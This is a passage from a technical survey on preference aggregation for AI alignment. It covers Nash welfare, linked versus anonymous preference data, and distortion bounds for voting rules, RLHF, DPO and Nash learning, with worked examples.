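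*Nash welfare*, the average logarithm of utility, avoids this conflict because it rises whenever everyone gains. It is defined only if every voter's utility is positive. The researchers approximate the logarithm by a polynomial of degree k, whose average depends only on the first k moments. If the highest utility is r times the lowest, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{r} - 1}{k + 1} \Bigl(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{r} + 1}\Bigr)^{k}$$

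Four moments bring this below 0.03 when r = 9, but ten moments bring it only to 0.11 when r = 100, because the logarithm is very steep near zero.

The paper concludes that one comparison per voter cannot in general support Nash welfare, but this is too pessimistic for its own noise-free model. If there is a candidate for whom every voter has positive utility, all the weight vectors lie in one half of the sphere, and one comparison per voter is enough to identify their whole distribution. A designer could make negative utilities positive by adding a constant to all of them, but the choice of constant would affect which candidate wins.

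### Choosing a set of answers

A system that can offer several answers may do better than one that must give a single compromise answer. *Top-choice welfare* scores a set of candidates by taking each voter's utility for their favourite in the set and averaging across voters.

Suppose the system offers two answers. If the electorate is split over detail, the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives every voter a favourite worth 1. If the electorate is split over summaries, that pair gives everyone 0, and the right choice is (0, 1) and (0, −1). Someone who has only one answer from each voter cannot know which pair to offer.

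For a general electorate, the researchers prove that the first 2Bd/ε moments, up to a constant factor, are enough to find a set within ε of the best, where d is the number of features and B bounds the utilities. With ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200 moments, and the 200th alone has more than a quadrillion distinct entries. They don't claim that so many are necessary, and in the example with two electorates the second moment is enough.

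### How far the assumptions carry

The symmetry argument needs questions in every direction. Pairs of real replies won't cover the directions evenly. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik showed that some sources of pairs leave the weights unrecoverable even for a single noise-free voter. Gautier and Kitamura's estimator compensates for uneven coverage by dividing each answer by the estimated density of questions in its question's direction, but this doesn't help with directions that no pair covers.

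Scaling every weight vector to length 1 matters even more, because the original lengths can affect which candidate has the highest average utility, and noise-free answers don't reveal those lengths. "Total utility" here means the total after scaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength.

If the strength of preferences can vary freely, the positive result no longer holds, as Procaccia and colleagues showed for Bradley–Terry voters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends that impossibility to every model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the utility gap. Repeated questions help if answers are noisy and the noise level is known. Aiyer and Shao use a Bradley–Terry model in which an option with a utility lead of L wins with probability σ(βL). Suppose β = 5, 70% of users prefer model P by 0.3, and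 30% prefer model Q by 0.8. Q has the higher average utility, by 0.03, but P wins 58% of single comparisons.

Their remedy is to have each user compare the same pair n times. If P wins W of those comparisons, the estimate of the user's utility gap is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\bigl(H_W - H_{n-W}\bigr), \qquad H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$$

The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially as n grows. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats any method needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. That can still be a lot of repeats for one person. In the example, the average estimate starts to favour Q only at about 30 repeats.

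When weights have unit length, the results for one and two comparisons still hold under Bradley–Terry noise. The noise changes only the constant c_d, but it can make c_d much smaller. If questions also have length 1, most utility gaps in 768 dimensions are so small that answers are almost coin tosses, and estimating the average takes nearly 2,000 times as many voters as without noise.

The theory also assumes that people answer honestly and that each person's answers are independent given that person's values. With two answers per person, any habit that affects both looks like a value that influences both. For example, annotators who always click the reply on the left would distort the second moment unless the researcher randomizes the order.

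### Keeping two answers linked

Many preference datasets don't record who gave each answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous yes-or-no answers identify the direction of the overall preference but not the kind of disagreement behind it. A 50–50 split between two replies could mean that every annotator is undecided, or that half of them pick the first reply 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. If each person answers twice, 25% pick the first reply both times in the undecided population, compared with 41% in the divided one.

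Shirali and colleagues use this difference to estimate how much utilities vary. Let J₁ be the probability that a random person picks the first reply both times, and J₂ the probability that they pick it once and then the second reply. The variance of the utility gap is approximately

$$\frac{J_1 - (J_1 + J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

where Δ̄ is the average gap and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. In practice they train a model to predict such pairs of answers, so nobody has to see the same question twice. They also prove that no method that works by minimizing an average loss can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous data.

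A random code that links two answers from the same person is enough to learn the spread of opinion, so the dataset doesn't need names. Deleting the code loses information that more unlinked answers can't replace.

### What pooled answers say about first choices

Pooled answers still put limits on how opinion is divided. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use them to bound the share of people who rank each option first. Everyone whose favourite is option i picks it in every comparison, so that share, wᵢ, is at most

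$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

where P(i ≻ j) is the share of answers that favour i over j. For the five voters, the bounds are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so they must be the exact shares.

Usually the bounds leave some doubt. Kim and colleagues give two electorates with identical pooled answers:

- In one, a third of the voters rank the options P, Q, R, a third Q, P, R and a third R, P, Q.
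- In the other, two-thirds rank them P, Q, R and one-third R, Q, P.

In both electorates, P beats Q, P beats R and Q beats R, each by two to one. But in the first, each option is the first choice of a third of the voters, while in the second, P is the first choice of two-thirds, R of one-third and Q of no one. Linked answers would distinguish the two electorates, since the share of people who pick P over both Q and R is one-third in the first and two-thirds in the second.

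Without links, Kim and colleagues choose an option at random, with probabilities proportional to the bounds. Here P has a probability of one half and Q and R a quarter each, so each option's probability is at least three-quarters of its share of first choices in either electorate. With M options, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of that share. If all comparisons are tied, the best such a method can do is give each option a probability of 1/M, although half the voters may have the same favourite.

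Kim and colleagues' method represented people's first choices more proportionally than a standard reward-based method, but the films it picked were less widely preferred. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, it gave every film a chance of being picked that was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked that film first, while the standard method gave some people's favourites no chance. But its pick beat a random film in only 60% of comparisons, against 78% for the standard method. The gains were less clear for language models. When the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted in replies, the guaranteed fraction was 14%, compared with 13% for direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect mainly to noise from using another language model to judge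 which group each reply suited.

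## How much welfare is lost when people report only rankings

A ranking records that a voter prefers a to b, but not by how much. A researcher who can choose the questions can still recover average utility, if everyone's weight vector has the same length. Someone who has only people's rankings of a fixed list of candidates can't, and any rule may then pick a candidate that is worth less to the voters in total than some other candidate. *Distortion* measures how bad this can get. For a rule f that picks the candidate f(σ) from the rankings σ,

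$$\text{dist}(f) = \max_{\sigma}\; \max_{u \text{ consistent with } \sigma} \frac{\max_c \sum_i u_i(c)}{\sum_i u_i(f(\sigma))}$$

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best candidate, and a distortion of 3 means that its choice may yield only a third of the achievable total welfare. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) traces the concept to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

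### A narrow majority and a strongly affected minority

Suppose 51 voters prefer a to b and 49 prefer b to a. Each voter has one unit of utility to divide between the two. The majority barely cares, and the minority cares a great deal:

| Voters | Utility of a | Utility of b |
|---|---|---|
| 51 who prefer a | just over 0.5 | just under 0.5 |
| 49 who prefer b | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 25.5 | 74.5 |

A majority vote picks a, although b is worth 2.9 times as much in total. Always siding with the minority is no safer, because the same ballots could come from a majority that cares which option wins and a minority that doesn't. In that case, the totals are 75.5 for a and 24.5 for b.

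With an even split, a deterministic rule risks a ratio of 3 whichever candidate it picks. A lottery does better. In the example, tossing a fair coin gives an expected total of 50, which lowers the ratio to 74.5/50, or about 1.5. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that 1.5 is the best possible ratio for two candidates. The paper's lottery picks each candidate with a probability equal to 84.3% of that candidate's vote share plus 15.7% of the rival's, so the two have equal chances only when the vote is tied.

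### Putting people on one scale

The totals in the table assume that people's units of utility are comparable, which rankings can't establish. If one voter's utilities were a million times larger than everyone else's, that voter's favourite would have the highest total. With no restriction on utilities, no deterministic rule has finite distortion, and with many voters the best lottery gives every candidate the same chance, whatever the ballots.

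Researchers therefore normalize utilities. Under the *unit-sum* assumption, each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Under *unit-range*, each voter's best candidate is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0. The choice of assumption can change which candidate is best. Suppose two voters like only X, and three voters like Y and Z equally and get nothing from X. Under unit-range, Y and Z each total 3 and X totals 2. Under unit-sum, the three voters get only 1/2 each from Y and from Z, so Y and Z each total 1.5 and X wins with 2. Both assumptions give voters a kind of equal influence, which is a moral judgement about how much each voter's preferences count that data could not confirm.

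### More candidates, weaker guarantees

Ebadian and colleagues computed the unit-sum distortion of several rules for small elections. The first three rows cover positional scoring rules. The randomized rules among them choose a candidate with probability proportional to its points.

| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
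| Favourite of a randomly drawn voter | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Best randomized scoring rule | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Lower bound for any rule, randomized or not | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

With m candidates, the best worst-case bound on the welfare loss grows in proportion to m² for deterministic rules and to √m for randomized ones. For chatbots, the candidates are all possible replies, so m is too large for these bounds to be useful.

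Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, achieves the m² rate, while Borda and Copeland have infinite distortion. These two rules may elect a compromise candidate whom everyone ranks second, and that candidate can be worth nothing to anyone, because voters may put their whole unit of utility on their first choice. A plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters, each of whom gets utility of at least 1/m from that candidate.

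### Distortion with linear utilities

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, replace the number of candidates with the number of features, d. Their rules return one candidate, or a lottery over candidates, instead of a feasible ranking, so they can elect a compromise that no weight vector puts first. The voters rank candidates truthfully, without noise. The model makes three further assumptions:

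- All features and weights are non-negative.
- Each candidate's features add up to 1, and so do each voter's weights.
- Every voter's weight vector is a weighted average of the candidates' feature vectors.

These assumptions are stronger than they look. The first excludes the two voters in the running example who dislike technical detail. We could include them by giving them a positive weight on a new feature, "absence of detail", but this adds a constant to their utilities, which changes the ratios between utilities while preserving the rankings. For example, adding 1 to utilities of 3 and 1 gives 4 and 2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2.

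The second assumption stops one candidate with an enormous feature value from pleasing a single voter more than all the others combined. It also turns features into proportions. Answer D, which has full detail and a full summary, would become (½, ½) and so count as half as detailed as A. The empty answer C could not be scaled. The third assumption rules out voters who get nothing from any candidate.

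The bounds also depend on how we normalize the vectors. If each vector's entries sum to 1, a voter with weights (0.6, 0.4) gets utility 0.6 from a candidate at (1, 0) but only 0.52 from one at (0.6, 0.4), so voters favour specialists. If each vector has Euclidean length 1 instead, a voter's ideal candidate is the one with their own mix.

The unit-sum model is the special case in which each candidate has its own feature, so its lower bounds carry over to the linear model with d in place of m. The linear model helps when there are more candidates than features. Adding a copy of a candidate could reorder the others in a pooled fit, but it doesn't change the possible weight vectors or any bound in d.

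### Maximum coordinate plurality

Plurality benefits only partly from features. A voter's favourite candidate gives them utility of at least 1/d. The voter's weight vector θ is an average of the candidates' feature vectors, so some candidate gives them utility of at least ⟨θ, θ⟩, which is at least 1/d because θ has d non-negative entries that add up to 1. With n voters and m candidates, a plurality winner has at least n/m supporters, so its total utility is at least n/(md), while no candidate's total can exceed n. The distortion is therefore at most md, and a similar argument gives nd when there are fewer voters than candidates.

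Copies show why m stays in the bound. Take ten copies of a candidate at (1, 0) and one candidate at (0, 1). Ten voters have weights (1, 0), and each happens to rank a different copy first. Two voters have weights (0.49, 0.51). The candidate at (0, 1) wins with two first places, although its total utility is 1.02 and each copy's is 10.98. More copies and more voters make the ratio as large as we like. (The example in the published proof doesn't work, because its winner is worth 1/d to every voter and not only to its supporters, which keeps the ratio below d. Examples like this one repair it when candidates greatly outnumber features.)

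*Maximum coordinate plurality* removes the copies first. For each feature, the rule shortlists the candidate with the highest value, then holds a plurality vote on the shortlist. In the example the shortlist is one copy and the candidate at (0, 1), and the copy wins by ten votes to two. The proof that distortion is at most d³ is short:

1. A voter's d weights add up to 1, so the largest, on some feature i, is at least 1/d.
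2. The weight vector is an average of feature vectors, so some candidate's value on feature i is at least that large. The candidate shortlisted for feature i therefore also has at least 1/d.
3. That candidate is worth at least 1/d × 1/d = 1/d² to the voter, and so is the voter's favourite on the shortlist.
4. The shortlist has at most d candidates, so the winner is the favourite of at least n/d voters. Its total utility is at least n/d³.
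5. No candidate's total exceeds n, so the ratio is at most d³.

For ten features, the guarantee is weak, at one thousandth of the best total. But no deterministic rule can guarantee much better than a factor of d². Suppose each candidate has its own feature, and the voters form d − 2 equal groups, each with a different favourite. Half the groups put candidate a in second place, and the other half put candidate b there.

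If the rule picks a or b, its pick may be worth nothing to anyone. If it picks the favourite of a group that ranks b second, that group may value every candidate equally, at 1/d, while nobody else values the pick. The voters who rank a second may value a at ½. The ratio is then at least d(d − 2)/4, or 20 for ten features. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik leave open the gap between d² and d³, and whether a deterministic rule that can't see the feature vectors can have any guarantee that depends only on d.

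### Stable lotteries

Randomizing brings the guarantee down to the order of √d. The *linear stable lottery rule* tosses a coin between two procedures.

The first procedure ignores the ballots and mixes the candidates so that their average feature vector x is as close as possible to (1/d, …, 1/d) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For this x, every voter's weights satisfy Σ θᵢ/xᵢ ≤ d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum times ⟨θ, x⟩ is at least 1, so the mixture is worth at least 1/d to every voter.

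The second procedure draws a committee of √d candidates from a *stable lottery* and picks a committee member at random. A lottery over committees of size k is stable if, for every candidate c, the expected number of voters who prefer c to every committee member is at most n/k. Earlier work proved that such a lottery always exists.

Now let c* be the best candidate, with total utility U*. A voter who doesn't prefer c* to the whole committee gets at least as much from some member as from c*. Only n/√d voters are expected to be exceptions, and each costs at most 1, so the members' combined utility is at least U* − n/√d on average. The first procedure has an expected total U₁ of at least n/d, so n/√d is at most √d U₁. If U₂ is the expected total from the second procedure, then

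$$\sqrt{d}\,U_2 + \sqrt{d}\,U_1 \ge U^*$$

The coin toss therefore achieves at least U*/(2√d).

No rule can guarantee a welfare loss factor of lower order than √d, where d is the number of features. Suppose there are 100 features and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Under any rule, at least one of these favourites has at most a 10% chance of winning. If its supporters care only about it and everyone else is indifferent, the expected welfare loss is a factor of at least 5.7. The upper bound for 100 features is a factor of 20.

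The first procedure can't be used if the feature vectors are unknown, but it isn't needed with committees of size 2d. Some candidate always has a total of at least n/d, so the exceptions account for a loss of at most half of U*, and a random committee member achieves at least U*/(4d). The best possible guarantee in this setting is between √d and d.

### The best candidate for the ballots at hand

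These bounds cover the worst ballots anyone could cast. For a particular set of ballots, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik compute the candidate with the best guarantee. Because utilities are linear, totals depend only on the average weight vector θ̄. Each ballot limits one voter's weights, and together the ballots define a region F of possible averages. Candidate c is certain to achieve at least a share β of the utility of c′ if

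$$\min_{\bar\theta \in F}\; \langle x_c - \beta x_{c'},\, \bar\theta \rangle \ge 0$$

For a fixed β this is a linear program, and a binary search finds the largest β that works. The rule compares each candidate with every rival and picks the candidate whose worst result is best.

For example, place P1, P2 and P3 at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and a compromise M at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Three voters rank them P1, M, P2, P3; P2, M, P3, P1; and P3, M, P1, P2. M is worth exactly ⅓ to each voter, so its total is 1. None of the others can total more than 1 + ⅓ + ⅓, so M's worst ratio is 1.67. P1's worst ratio is 5, because P1 might total only ⅓ while P3 totals 1⅔. By symmetry, P2 and P3 also have a worst ratio of 5, so the rule elects M. If only the rankings were known, and not the feature vectors, M could be worth nothing to any voter.

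To find the best lottery, the algorithm starts with a few possible averages and solves for the lottery that does best against them. It then searches F for an average that violates the resulting guarantee, adds it to the set, and solves again, repeating the process. Both versions also accept partial rankings.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik tested the rules on two datasets. The first was MovieLens, which has about 100,000 ratings of 1,700 films. From it they drew elections with 100 voters and 25 films, using 20 random samples for each number of features. The second was a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion, and the researchers represented the statements with language-model embeddings. The two optimized rules had the best worst-case ratios, and their lead over plurality, maximum coordinate plurality, the stable lottery rule and other standard rules tended to grow with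 the number of features.

That result was inevitable, since the optimized rules minimize the quantity on which the researchers scored them. The other findings are more informative. Worst-case ratios fell as features were added, although the theoretical lower bounds rise, so the electorates in the proofs are a poor guide to these data. Plain plurality also did surprisingly well when measured against the voters' modelled utilities. In the film data, however, those utilities came from a linear model that the researchers fitted with the required non-negative, normalized vectors, so the test can't show how much welfare is lost when people's tastes don't have that form.

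### When answers are noisy

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) drop the linear structure and assume noisy answers instead. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people answer by the Bradley–Terry model, with every utility gap multiplied by the same number β. They draw people and pairs of alternatives at random and compare average utilities as the number of answers grows without limit. The result is still a worst case over populations, but not over samples.

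Noisy answers again carry information about the strength of preferences. Let p(x, y) be the share of answers that favour x over y, and let U be average utility. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

$$p(x, y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\bigl(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\bigr), \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \frac12}{\beta}$$

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy, meaning a distribution over replies, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against every other permitted policy, including the best one. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times that of the trained policy. This ratio equals

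$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

If people pick their least favourite reply over their favourite in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, however many replies there are.

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a smaller loss. Suppose 19% of people value reply a at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can distinguish a from the other replies, although its average utility is 2.3 times theirs.

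For large β, the bounds for methods used in alignment are:

| Method | Any policy permitted | Policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | between about β and β²/4 | at least exponential in β |

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since lowered the β²/4, which comes from the Borda count, to about β.

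The exponential case in the table has three replies. Most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, and a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and because of the minority's votes, b beats c slightly more often than a does. The fitted reward therefore puts b above a. If the original model almost never writes c and training can't move far from that model, RLHF selects b, whose average utility is far below a's. For some ways of pairing replies, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how RLHF performs when the compared replies come from the original model itself, which is closer to common practice.

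The shared β replaces normalization as the assumption that makes people's utilities comparable, so someone who only answers more carefully is again treated as caring more. The guarantee also weakens as people answer more reliably and disappears when they make no mistakes.

Measured losses can be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one noise-free comparison per person, a case for which the theory gives no guarantee. They compared each policy with the best single lottery for each of six overlapping groups. Nash learning, which used the whole population's answers, had an average distortion of 1.28 in the worst-off group. That was worse than the 1.12 from serving every coffee equally often, which uses no answers. Their method, which lets the lottery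 depend on a person's groups, reached 1.08. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data, and there is less room to choose badly among four coffees than among an open-ended set of replies.

### Guarantees or axioms

A rule can have a distortion guarantee and still fail a basic axiom. Maximum coordinate plurality has distortion bounded in terms of d, but it can reject a candidate that every voter ranks first. For example, if the candidates are at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and every voter has weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), then the first candidate gives each voter utility 0.415 and the others give 0.275. But the first candidate doesn't have the highest value on any feature, so the rule doesn't shortlist it.

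This conflict is easy to remove. If everyone prefers some other candidate to the winner, switching to that candidate can only raise total utility, so a rule can respect unanimity without weakening any distortion guarantee.

When voters rank candidates without noise, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has infinite distortion in the unit-sum model, and therefore in the linear one too. Gölz and colleagues regard this as a drawback of the classical framework, because the framework favours plurality, a rule that few social choice theorists defend. Alipour and Goyal show that the comparison reverses if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Copeland and Borda then have a distortion of at most twice the Nash learning bound, or 4.7 at β = 4.6, for any number of candidates. Plurality's distortion grows with the number of candidates until it reaches a level exponential in β.

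Distortion ranks plurality first under one model of how people answer and near the bottom under another, so it is a weak basis for choosing a rule unless the designer knows which model fits. It also evaluates only the winner, although *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) extends it to output rankings in a related setting, where the distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad the candidate is for that voter. The axioms constrain the whole ranking and need neither a model of how people answer nor a common scale of utility. But they don't distinguish violations that lose almost no welfare, like the reversed near-tie in the six-candidate example, from violations that lose most of the achievable welfare.

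A designer who worries about strongly affected minorities may gain more by asking voters for more information than by improving the voting rule. In the distance setting, *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) finds that one extra bit per voter, indicating whether the preference is strong, greatly improves the guarantee. In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah study rules that can query each person for λ utility values as well as a ranking. With m candidates and more voters than candidates, distortion then grows only as m^(1/λ). For 100 candidates, this is 10 with two queries per person and about 3 with four, up to a constant factor. The answers are still numbers on each person's own scale, so someone has to decide how to compare them.
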